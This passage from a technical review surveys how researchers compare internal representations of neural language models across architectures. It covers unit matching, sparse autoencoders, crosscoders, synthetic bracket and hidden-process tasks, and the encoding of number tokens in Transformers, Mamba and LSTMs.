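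A direct comparison on text would not be difficult. The LSTM and gated CNN language models that Peters and colleagues probed in 2018 were trained on the same task and had 1,024 units per word at every layer. With 100,000 independent word positions, the chance level of CKA between two such layers would be about 0.01 in the idealised case. Words from the same sentence are not independent, so a real study would need more positions.

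## Evidence from matching individual units and features

To find which units or features two networks have in common, researchers pair the units of one network with those of the other, or extract features from the activations and pair those. A similarity score for two whole layers, even a high one, doesn't identify these matches. The main studies of text models cover recurrent networks, Transformers and Mamba, but no purely convolutional networks.

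### Three ways to pair units

Most methods start by correlating every unit of one network with every unit of the other. Correlation is unaffected by a unit's scale, and its absolute value is also unaffected by the unit's sign, which is arbitrary in an ordinary LSTM.

The simplest method gives each unit the *best single correlation* it has with any unit in the other network:

$$s_i = \max_j |r_{ij}|$$

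Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ of the first network and unit $j$ of the second. Several units may end up with the same partner. *One-to-one assignment* prevents this by giving every unit its own partner $\pi(i)$ and choosing the partners so that the total correlation is as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i |r_{i\pi(i)}|$$

The two methods can disagree even for three units. Suppose three CNN units and three LSTM units have these correlations (the numbers are invented):

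| | LSTM unit 1 | LSTM unit 2 | LSTM unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN unit 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| CNN unit 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| CNN unit 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Matching each CNN unit to its most correlated LSTM unit pairs CNN units 1 and 2 both with LSTM unit 1 and gives an average correlation of 0.78. The best one-to-one assignment pairs CNN unit 1 with LSTM unit 2 and CNN unit 2 with LSTM unit 1, for an average of 0.75. A greedy shortcut, which repeatedly fixes the highest remaining correlation, pairs the two first units at 0.90, but this leaves CNN unit 2 with a partner at 0.30 and lowers the average to 0.60. Matching in the other direction, from each LSTM unit to its most correlated CNN unit, gives an average of 0.77.

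*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) applied both methods to four image CNNs that differed only in random initialisation. In the first layer, most units had the same partner under either method. Units' highest correlations with a unit in another network ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some had no close counterpart even in a network of the same design. Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching must pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. The average correlation was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth.

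Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships that correlation misses. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

*Regression* is a more permissive method that predicts one unit from a weighted sum of all the units in the other layer. In the earlier table of film sentences, no unit of the rotated network C closely matches a unit of network A, but regression predicts each unit of A perfectly. Regression therefore tests whether a unit's information is present anywhere in the other layer.

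Regression is also more likely to produce a match by chance. If activations on 1,000 sentences were unrelated and normally distributed, the highest correlation between one unit and any of 300 candidate units would be about 0.1. A regression on all 300 units would give a correlation of about $\sqrt{300/1{,}000} \approx 0.55$ between the unit's activations and the predicted ones, unless it was tested on new sentences.

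Matching groups of units is a compromise between the two extremes. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) defines a match as a pair of unit sets, one from each network, that span approximately the same subspace. A *simple match* cannot be split into smaller matches. If many simple matches consist of one unit from each network, the networks are similar at the level of units. If all the simple matches are large, the representations differ at least in detail. A and C have only one simple match, which contains both units of each.

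### Units that recur across translation models

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) used correlations between text models to find important units. They tested a single architecture, a two-layer LSTM encoder and decoder with attention and 500 units per layer. As in the language models of Peters and colleagues, a small convolutional network computed the word vectors from characters. They trained 18 such models, three for each of six tasks: translating English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and reproducing the English input. The three models for each task learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences.

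They ranked the units in the encoder's top layer in several ways. Two of the rankings use the best single correlation of unit $i$ with each other model $m'$:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(i) = \max_{m'} \max_j |r_{ij}^{m'}|, \qquad \mathrm{MinCorr}(i) = \min_{m'} \max_j |r_{ij}^{m'}|$$

A unit whose best correlations are 0.9 in one other model and 0.2 in another has a MaxCorr of 0.9 and a MinCorr of 0.2. A unit that reaches 0.6 in both models scores 0.6 on both measures, so it ranks below the first unit on MaxCorr and above it on MinCorr. The other two methods were SVCCA, which ranks directions instead of units, and regression on a whole layer of another model.

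Bau and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked units mattered by setting units to zero for every word before the decoder ran. In an English–Spanish model, deleting the top 50 units lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 BLEU points under all three unit rankings, while deleting the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. For SVCCA, deleting the top five directions lowered it by 15 points. MaxCorr also separated important from unimportant units in models for other language pairs.

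The top units encoded fairly simple properties. A word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance in activation for one unit near the top of several rankings, and word identity explained 94% for another. Rankings based on single correlations tended to place position units higher, while those based on regression and SVCCA placed word-identity units higher. Bau and colleagues infer that an encoder can represent position in a few units but spreads word identity over many.

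An LSTM can count words as it processes a sentence, but a convolutional unit far from the ends of the sentence receives no information about its position unless the input marks positions. Some of the LSTM units that recur most reliably across models may therefore have no counterpart in an ordinary CNN, even if the two networks treat words similarly.

Some units that tracked more linguistic properties also recurred. In each of the 15 translation models, Bau and colleagues looked for the unit that best indicated whether a word was inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. In 13 models, this unit ranked among the top 40 of 500 by MaxCorr. A unit that tracked verb tense in one English–Arabic model had counterparts in the other two, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.57. Its strongest correlation was −0.69 in the French models and −0.51 in the Chinese ones, so a search for positive correlations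 alone would have missed these counterparts. In the models that only copied English, its strongest correlation was −0.33. All the models had the same architecture, so the training task evidently affects which units recur.

### Recurrent models and Transformers with different units

Wu and colleagues extended unit matching to different architectures. Two of their models were recurrent, the original ELMo with two hidden layers and a larger version with four. The others were Transformers: a variant of ELMo, GPT, and two sizes each of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet. Wu and colleagues ran all the models on the Penn Treebank development set and compared every pair of layers.

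How similar the models appeared depended strongly on the measure. When each unit was matched to its single most correlated counterpart, units were similar across layers of the same model but very different between models. Similarity between models was fairly high under CKA, which compares whole layers. Regression gave the highest scores between models, so a weighted sum of one model's units could often reproduce a single unit of another. Wu and colleagues concluded that different architectures may have similar representations but different individual neurons. Results were much the same on a second corpus, the English Web Treebank.

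Architecture partly explains why individual units match more closely within a model than between models. A Transformer's residual stream directly connects each unit in one layer to the same coordinate in the next, while separately trained models have no such connection.

It is also hard to say how much of the difference between models comes from architecture. A unit in the recurrent ELMo might lack a counterpart in BERT because of the architecture, the training objective, the training text or the random seed. Wu and colleagues found evidence that the training objective matters, but that evidence concerns whole layers and may not apply to individual units.

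Their control with untrained networks doesn't settle this, because it used CKA and therefore gives no chance level for matches between units.

The study also lacked a seed baseline for units, meaning a comparison between networks that differ only in their random initialisation, and this is its most important gap. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier research on such Transformers found that only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal. If networks of the same design share so few units, then finding different units in an LSTM and a Transformer is weak evidence that architecture causes the difference.

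Wu and colleagues also subtracted each layer's average SVCCA similarity to other layers from its average unit-matching score. The difference mostly rose with depth, which suggests that higher layers concentrate more information in individual units. The ELMo models seemed less localised than some of the others, but they also had fewer layers. The deeper ELMo and its Transformer variant came from the 2018 study by Peters and colleagues, which had also trained a gated CNN. Wu and colleagues did not include the CNN, so their results do not show whether convolutional units would match recurrent ones any better.

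### From units to learned features

One reason that units match poorly is that a unit can mix several features. Networks may even represent more features than they have units, provided that few of the features occur at once. In that case two networks can have exactly the same features although no linear map aligns their activations. Consider two invented networks with two units each, and sentences that have exactly one of four properties:

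| Property of the sentence | Network D | Network E |
|---|---|---|
| negation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| praise | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| question | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| past tense | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

D's first unit is positive for negation and negative for questions, while E's is positive for negation and negative for praise. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, every unit of D has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with every unit of E. Predicting a unit of D from all of E's units by regression raises the correlation only to 0.71. Both networks still distinguish the same four properties, each with its own direction.

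A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover them. It first computes a list of feature activations from the network's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training brings $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$, while a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$ keeps most of them at zero. Four features are enough for network D, each with $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ equal to the same direction in the table. ReLU then separates the positive side of the first unit (negation) from the negative side (questions). An autoencoder for E can use E's directions in the same way, and each of D's features then has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart in E.

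The method relies on the features being sparse. In D, a negated question would be represented as $(1, 0) + (-1, 0) = (0, 0)$, so no autoencoder could detect either property.

### Features shared by a Transformer and Mamba

Wang and colleagues used SAEs to compare Pythia, a Transformer with 160 million parameters, and a Mamba model with 130 million. Both had learned from the same text with the same tokeniser. Wang and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, recorded its highest correlation with any of the roughly 590,000 features across Mamba's layers.

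In the version that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, this best correlation averaged 0.681. It exceeded 0.7 for more than 55% of Pythia features and 0.95 for more than 25%. As a chance baseline, they matched Pythia's features with those of a random autoencoder that had the same number of features and the same sparsity, which gave an average below 0.2. Neurons matched much less well than features. The best correlation between Pythia's neurons and Mamba's closest equivalents averaged 0.291, compared with 0.078 for a random baseline, and it exceeded 0.4 for fewer than 15% of neurons.

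The more informative baselines come from retraining. Pythia's features had an average best correlation of 0.725 with those of a second Pythia model trained from another seed. Features from two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model reached 0.806. The correlation between Pythia and Mamba, 0.681, is 0.319 below a perfect 1. Retraining the autoencoders accounts for 0.194 of that gap, retraining the Transformer for a further 0.081, and switching to Mamba for the remaining 0.044.

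That last figure is higher than the 0.02 in the 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues. The text on which they ran the models explains the change. The preprint used the web collection OpenWebText and the published version mainly used SlimPajama, but the published version also repeats the comparison on OpenWebText and obtains the old figures. It varies several other choices as well:

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model | Cost of changing architecture |
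|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.044 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.037 |
| Twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.032 |
| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.044 |
| Twice the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.046 |
| Autoencoder that keeps only the strongest features | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.037 |
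| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.055 |

Changing architecture lowers the correlation in every row, but only by a small amount (the second column minus the first). The correlations themselves vary much more. The larger Pythia and Mamba models score higher (0.792) than the two small Pythia models in the main experiment (0.725), even though only the small pair shares an architecture. A single average from one study therefore can't be compared with an average from another.

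Individual features also vary around these averages. For more than 60% of Pythia features, the match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the match in the second Pythia model. For 90%, the change from the second Pythia model to Mamba was between −0.23 and 0.07. Most features therefore match about as well across architectures as across seeds, but some match considerably worse across architectures.

The direction of the search also affected the scores. Matching Mamba's features to Pythia's gave an average of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for matching Pythia's to Mamba's. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba's larger share of simple, low-level features, which are easier to match.

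### What kinds of features match

Features with a correlation near 1 were typically very simple, such as those that fire on a particular word, prefix or punctuation mark. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each feature's complexity from the passages that activated it most. More complex features tended to have lower correlations, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythia models. Features whose best correlation was below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

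Two features can have the same theme but correlate weakly because they respond most strongly to different examples. In one pair with a correlation below 0.4, the Pythia feature fired on particular kinds of written work, such as treatises and biographies, and the Mamba feature fired on words related to books, videos and events. Because of such cases, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that only one architecture had.

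The simplest features might also appear in an untrained network. A feature that fires only on an opening parenthesis, for example, requires the model to do little more than keep track of the current token. The random autoencoder doesn't test this, because it replaces the learned features but keeps the trained model. Training SAEs on an untrained Mamba would show how much of the 0.681 depends on Mamba's training.

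Repeating the comparison with RWKV, a hybrid of a recurrent network and a Transformer, gave similar but slightly lower correlations. Wang and colleagues did not test an LSTM or a CNN. Their method could be applied to both, since it doesn't require units or layers to correspond. But the drop in correlation, which was small when Mamba replaced a Transformer, may be larger between a CNN and an LSTM, because they usually have much less in common than Mamba and Pythia.

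### Split features and the choice of threshold

Two SAEs trained on the same activations may divide them differently. Suppose an LSTM's autoencoder has a single negation feature that fires on 1% of words. A CNN's autoencoder has two, one for "not" and one for every other negation, and each fires on half of those words. If every feature has a value of 1 when it fires, the correlation between the LSTM's feature and either of the CNN's is

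$$\frac{0.005 - 0.01 \times 0.005}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.005 \times 0.995}} \approx 0.71$$

The negation feature would have a match in the CNN at a threshold of 0.7 but look specific to the LSTM at 0.75, even though the CNN's two features add up to exactly the LSTM's one. The same kind of split could occur between two autoencoders trained on a single LSTM, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how many features pass it when only the autoencoder is retrained.

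The effect of the threshold is extreme in a study from September 2026. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and the smaller Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether a feature fired on each token, not how strongly, and scored each pair by *Jaccard similarity*:

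$$J = \frac{\text{tokens on which both features fire}}{\text{tokens on which at least one fires}}$$

Nagaraj and colleagues scored each Mamba feature by its highest Jaccard similarity with any Pythia feature. They counted a score above 0.35 as strong alignment, and 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features (99.98%) exceeded this threshold. They describe this as preliminary support for universality.

The researchers chose the threshold only after seeing the scores, which all lay between 0.234 and 0.412. A threshold of 0.42 would have matched none of the features, and one of 0.23 would have matched all of them. If two features fire equally often and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.35, each fires on only about 52% of the tokens where the other does. Even the split negation feature would score 0.5, higher than any pair in the study.

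There is also no chance baseline, as Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge. For two unrelated features that fire on shares $p$ and $q$ of the tokens, the expected similarity is roughly

$$J \approx \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

If a Pythia feature fired on nearly every token, then $q$ would be close to 1 and $J$ close to $p$. Any Mamba feature that fired on 38% of tokens would score about 0.38 with it, whatever the two features represented. Such frequent firing would be unusual for an SAE, but it could explain why the scores fall in a narrow range and never approach 1. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report how often the features fire.

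Another difficulty is that Pythia's dictionary had 32,768 features and Mamba's had 12,288, so each Mamba feature had many candidates for a good match. The smaller dictionary may also have forced Mamba's autoencoder to combine features. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a Mamba feature that fired on timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses, hyphens and some capital letters, while its closest Pythia counterpart fired only on the line break after a timestamp. They hypothesize that Mamba mixes such formatting details because its recurrent state has limited room, but they took activations from the vectors passed between layers and did not examine the recurrent state itself.

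### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* avoids matching features after training by learning one dictionary for both models. For each token, it combines the two models' activations into a single list of feature activations and rebuilds each model's vector from that list. Every feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ in model A and a direction $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ in model B, and the models can differ in width. The relative length of the directions indicates which model uses the feature:

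$$R_i^A = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 that it belongs almost entirely to A.

The training objective is biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both vectors reduces the error on both. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to correct this with *dedicated features*. They divided the dictionary in advance into features for A alone, features for B alone and shared features. The features for A alone have no direction in B, so they cannot help rebuild B's vector.

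Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B. They describe these as different architectures, but all four models are Transformers. In the main experiments, they reserved 5% of the crosscoder's dictionary for features specific to one model or the other, and they also tried 1% and 3%. They chose these percentages themselves, so the study doesn't measure what share of features the models have in common. The crosscoder with reserved features and an ordinary one both explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, so reconstruction quality can't be used to find the right percentage either.

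Real models have no known correct answer to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data. The data had 2,048 features, of which 2.5% were specific to each model. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of these model-specific features than the ordinary one, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every feature. But it generally also produced more false positives, including shared features that it assigned to a single model.

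For Llama and Qwen, a separate test checked whether a feature was exclusive to one model. It used a learned linear map between the two models' activations to transfer the feature's direction to the other model, then used that direction to alter the other model's outputs. A language model rated how similar the effect was in the two models. Under this test, the dedicated features were more often exclusive than the 500 features per model that the ordinary crosscoder marked as most one-sided. The ordinary crosscoder's most Llama-specific features had an average $R$ of only 0.89, so their directions in Llama were roughly eight times as long as those in Qwen.

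Even if a feature passes this test, the other model may still have the idea it represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, but they stress that Llama may contain information about those positions without having a corresponding direction. The Qwen feature appeared in all three runs with different seeds, while a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. Most of the features assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

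A crosscoder could in principle compare a CNN with an LSTM, provided that each pair of activations came from the same word or sentence. It would be most useful for finding candidate differences, such as a position feature that only the LSTM has. To estimate how many features the two networks share, a researcher would first have to train crosscoders on a pair of CNNs and on a pair of LSTMs, with only the random seed differing within each pair, and count the features that seem exclusive to one network.

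## Evidence from models trained on data whose structure is known

When a CNN and an LSTM trained on film reviews differ, the difference is hard to interpret because nobody knows which features a good model of film reviews should have. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves. If every sequence consists of correctly nested brackets, for example, they can work out what a network has to remember at each position and check whether each architecture encodes it. A similar check is possible for the few parts of ordinary language whose structure is known, such as numbers.

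### Nested brackets and other small tasks

*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compared two-layer Transformers, LSTMs and GRUs of matched capacity trained on five synthetic tasks from modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock), formal languages and associative retrieval. It computed CKA between layers for each pair of architectures and averaged the scores over eight random seeds. It also measured seed baselines and trained linear probes on each layer.

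The LSTM and the GRU resembled each other more than either resembled the Transformer, particularly on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested brackets of two types. On Dyck-2, a normalised index of convergence was 0.90 between the two recurrent networks and 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the Transformer.

However, the recurrent networks learned the tasks much better than the Transformer did under the fixed training protocol, so the Transformer's poorer learning may explain some of the low similarity. CKA between architectures also remained moderate when all the models performed near chance, which the study attributes to shared heuristics or to structure in the dataset. For instance, two networks that have learned only to tell opening brackets from closing ones could represent many inputs similarly, even though neither can match a pair.

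Networks can also track different properties of the same brackets. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that the *depth* of nesting is only a count. To determine which bracket may close next, a network needs the *stack*, the ordered list of brackets that are still open.

| Brackets read so far | Depth | Stack | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( [ | 2 | ( [ | ] |
| [ ( | 2 | [ ( | ) |
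| ( [ ] ( | 2 | ( ( | ) |

A network that encodes only depth can give all three sequences the same vector, while one that encodes the stack must give each a different vector. A probe for depth could succeed on both networks.

Jiang trained four-layer networks of several designs on sequences of 40 symbols. One task was to report bracket depth. Another was *parity*, or whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The third was to keep track of three objects as a series of swaps and rotations rearranges them, which depends on the order of the moves. Linear probes showed at which layers the answer became readable:

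| Task | Transformer | Mamba, LSTM and GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Parity and rearrangements | improves from layer to layer | weak in early layers, nearly perfect at the last |
| Bracket depth | at its maximum from the first layer | improves from layer to layer |

The correspondence between Transformer and LSTM layers therefore seems to depend on the task, which is another reason not to pair layers in advance. The Transformer probably succeeds early on depth because depth equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, and an attention layer that averages over all earlier brackets comes close to computing this difference. Jiang presents the pattern as an observation, not a result, and an attempt to turn it into a predictive rule failed.

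Accurate networks can represent the same known structure in different ways. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that two-layer Transformers can handle nested brackets of bounded length with many attention patterns that look nothing like a stack, including attention spread evenly over all positions. Two networks could therefore have a low similarity score even if both have fully learned the task.

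Similar structure can also appear in different parts of two networks. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes recurrent networks that at first keep many hidden states apart and later merge them, until they work like the states of a small automaton, which needs only two states for parity. In a one-layer Transformer trained on modular subtraction, the same kind of merging appeared in the attention matrix but not in the hidden vectors, so comparing only the hidden vectors would have missed it.

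### Predicting a hidden process

For some artificial data, theory predicts the geometry that a network's representations could have. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) takes some of its data from a machine with three hidden states, 0, 1 and 2. At each step, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.15 each. It then prints the number of its new state with probability 0.6, or one of the other two numbers with probability 0.2 each.

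An observer who sees only the digits can do no better than keep a *belief*, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every digit. If $\mathbf{b}$ is the current belief, written as a row, and $\mathbf{T}^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of moving between each pair of states and printing $x$, the new belief is

$$\mathbf{b}' = \frac{\mathbf{b}\,\mathbf{T}^{(x)}}{\mathbf{b}\,\mathbf{T}^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

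The denominator makes the three probabilities add up to 1. Starting with no information, the observer's belief changes as follows:

| Digits so far | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0, 1 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 1, 0 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Over all possible sequences, the points form a fractal pattern. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* trained networks to predict the next symbol of such a process, then looked for a single linear map, plus a constant, from a network's activations to the correct beliefs. Such maps reproduced the pattern for both Transformers and recurrent networks. They also worked for two processes that no machine with finitely many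 ordinary hidden states can generate.

This is good evidence of shared information but weaker evidence of shared geometry, because the fitted map can stretch the activations. Success at the task also accounts for some of the agreement. Shai and colleagues note that in their processes each belief corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for the next symbol. A network that predicts those probabilities well must therefore encode the belief in some form by its last layer, whatever its architecture. The more informative finding is that a linear map could recover the belief, since good prediction doesn't guarantee this.

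Shai and colleagues then studied data from several hidden machines running at once. Suppose two unrelated switches are on with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4. A *joint* representation lists the probability of every combination:

- both on: 0.28
- only the first on: 0.42
- only the second on: 0.12
- neither on: 0.18

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the list has three free numbers. A *factored* representation stores only the original two, 0.7 and 0.4, each in its own direction. The difference in size grows quickly with the number of machines. Shai and colleagues combined five machines, each with a three-dimensional hidden space. A joint representation of these needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while a factored one needs $5 \times 2 = 10$. At each step, the networks received one of 432 possible tokens, with nothing to indicate that it came from five sources.

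In the trained Transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed about 135. A simple RNN with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 units needed about 16. A 32-unit LSTM behaved like a simple RNN of roughly twice its size. In all the networks, linear maps could recover the beliefs about all five machines.

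Networks with 32 or 64 units are too small for the 135-dimensional joint representation, so they had to compress it or do without it. The simple RNN with 256 units gives the most informative recurrent result, because it could have held the whole joint representation but still came much closer to the factored one. A low number of dimensions doesn't show that each machine has its own directions, so Shai and colleagues tested this in the Transformer by varying one machine's output while holding the other four fixed. During training, the two main directions for each machine became nearly orthogonal to those for the others.

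In a further experiment with Transformers, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so that a factored representation necessarily lost information. The networks still learned a representation of about ten dimensions early in training and added more dimensions only later. Two networks stopped at different stages could therefore differ in geometry even if longer training would have made them more alike. The researchers leave open whether the differences between recurrent networks and Transformers come from the course of training or from a lasting bias of each design.

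### Numbers in ordinary text

Numbers make a similar test possible with real language. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, using a tokeniser that gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. Three of the models were a Transformer and two recent recurrent designs with linear state updates, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, each with between 316 and 320 million parameters. The fourth was a 12-layer LSTM with 232 million.

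Fu and colleagues compared the vectors that the models had learned for the thousand number tokens. This avoids the problem of aligning positions or layers, since every model has exactly one such vector for each number. They first looked for periodic patterns. If $\mathbf{e}(n)$ is the vector for the number $n$, and $N = 1{,}000$, the pattern that repeats every $T$ numbers has the strength $\|\mathbf{F}_{1/T}\|^2$, where

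$$\mathbf{F}_{1/T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{e}(n)\, e^{-2\pi i n/T}$$

All four models had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. So did published models of many designs, including GPT-2 and Mamba, and the much simpler GloVe vectors.

They then trained a linear probe to read off the remainder when a number is divided by $T$, which for $T = 10$ is its last digit. They scored the probe by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy:

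$$\kappa = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

For the last digit, the Transformer scored 85 (about 87% accuracy) and Gated DeltaNet scored 78 (about 80%). The LSTM was at chance, even though its peak at period 10 was stronger than the Transformer's.

### How a strong pattern can be unreadable

A small example, based on Fu and colleagues' proof, shows how this can happen. Suppose two networks, P and Q, each represent the numbers 0 to 5 with a single unit:

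| Number | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5 |

In P, the even numbers average 0.1 and the odd numbers 1.1. In Q, the averages are 2 and 3. The gap is 1 in both networks, so the period-2 pattern has the same strength, 1.5. But a threshold of 0.6 separates even from odd numbers perfectly in P, while no threshold in Q classifies more than four of the six numbers correctly. If Q continued in the same way up to 999, the best threshold would classify only 50.1% of them correctly.

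The strength of a period depends on the averages of the classes, here the even and the odd numbers. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total strength of period $T$ and its harmonics (the patterns that repeat a whole number of times within $T$). Fu and colleagues show that

$$\Phi_T = N \cdot \mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{S}_B)$$

where $\mathbf{S}_B$ is the covariance matrix of the class averages and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up its variances. The spread within each class, $\mathbf{S}_W$, does not enter the formula. They prove that $\Phi_T$ can be as large as one likes while every linear probe stays arbitrarily close to chance.

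Their theorem also states the converse, that a linear probe can't beat chance if $\Phi_T$ is zero. This is too strong, because equal averages rule out only perfect separation. If three even numbers had the values 0, 0 and 3 and three odd numbers all had the value 1, both averages would be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would classify five of the six correctly. The counterexample doesn't affect the result about the LSTM, which had a strong peak.

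With many units, a probe can look for the direction $\mathbf{v}$ in which the classes are furthest apart relative to their spread:

$$\max_{\mathbf{v}} \frac{\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{S}_B \mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{S}_W \mathbf{v}}$$

This ratio was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the Transformer. Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to the LSTM's very uneven spread within classes, with a variance 8,569 times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest. Uneven spread makes classes overlap only when they differ mainly along the wide directions, since a difference along a narrow direction could still separate them.

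### Word frequency as the source of the shared pattern

The periodic peaks may arise simply because some numbers, such as round ones, occur more often than others. Fu and colleagues tested this by representing each number only by its frequency in the training text. These frequencies had peaks at the same periods, and a probe on them performed at chance, as it did for the LSTM. The LSTM's pattern of peaks closely resembled that of the frequencies, so its vectors may have captured little about numbers beyond how common they are.

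The group also retrained the Transformer with various kinds of information removed. The peaks remained every time, but the probe's score for the last digit changed considerably:

| What the Transformer could learn from | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each separate block of text | 77.2 |
| Separate windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in each block | 53.0 |
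| Separate windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| One number in each block | 45.0 |
| Separate windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies preserved | chance |

The last digit therefore became readable because of the words and other numbers that appear near each number. The frequencies alone produced the peaks. A study that compared only the peaks in a CNN and an LSTM would have found a striking similarity that the shared training text is enough to explain.

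### Which part of the LSTM was responsible

Some recurrent networks, including Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, can learn the structure of numbers. The LSTM improved when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which gave it a residual stream like a Transformer's. Its kappa rose from chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even, and the unevenness of its spread fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to four had made no difference. The lack of residual connections therefore explains much of the failure, but perhaps not all of it, because the original LSTM also had fewer parameters than the other models and none of their normalisation layers.

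Training choices also affected the scores. The scores of 85 and 78 come from models trained with the Muon optimiser, whereas Fu and colleagues trained the LSTM with the more common AdamW.

| Model | Kappa with Muon | Kappa with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | near 0 |

The LSTM remains far behind under AdamW, so the optimiser alone does not explain its failure. But the Transformer and Mamba-2 swap places, so if a study used only one optimiser, that choice would determine which of these two designs appeared to make the last digit easier to read.

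### Different geometry, similar dynamics

The LSTM and the Transformer shared a pattern that hid an important difference. Networks can also look different while solving a task in much the same way. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* trained simple RNNs, LSTMs, GRUs and a fourth, gated design on three tasks that don't involve text. It trained each design with every combination of several activation functions, sizes and strengths of regularisation, using 30 seeds per combination, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

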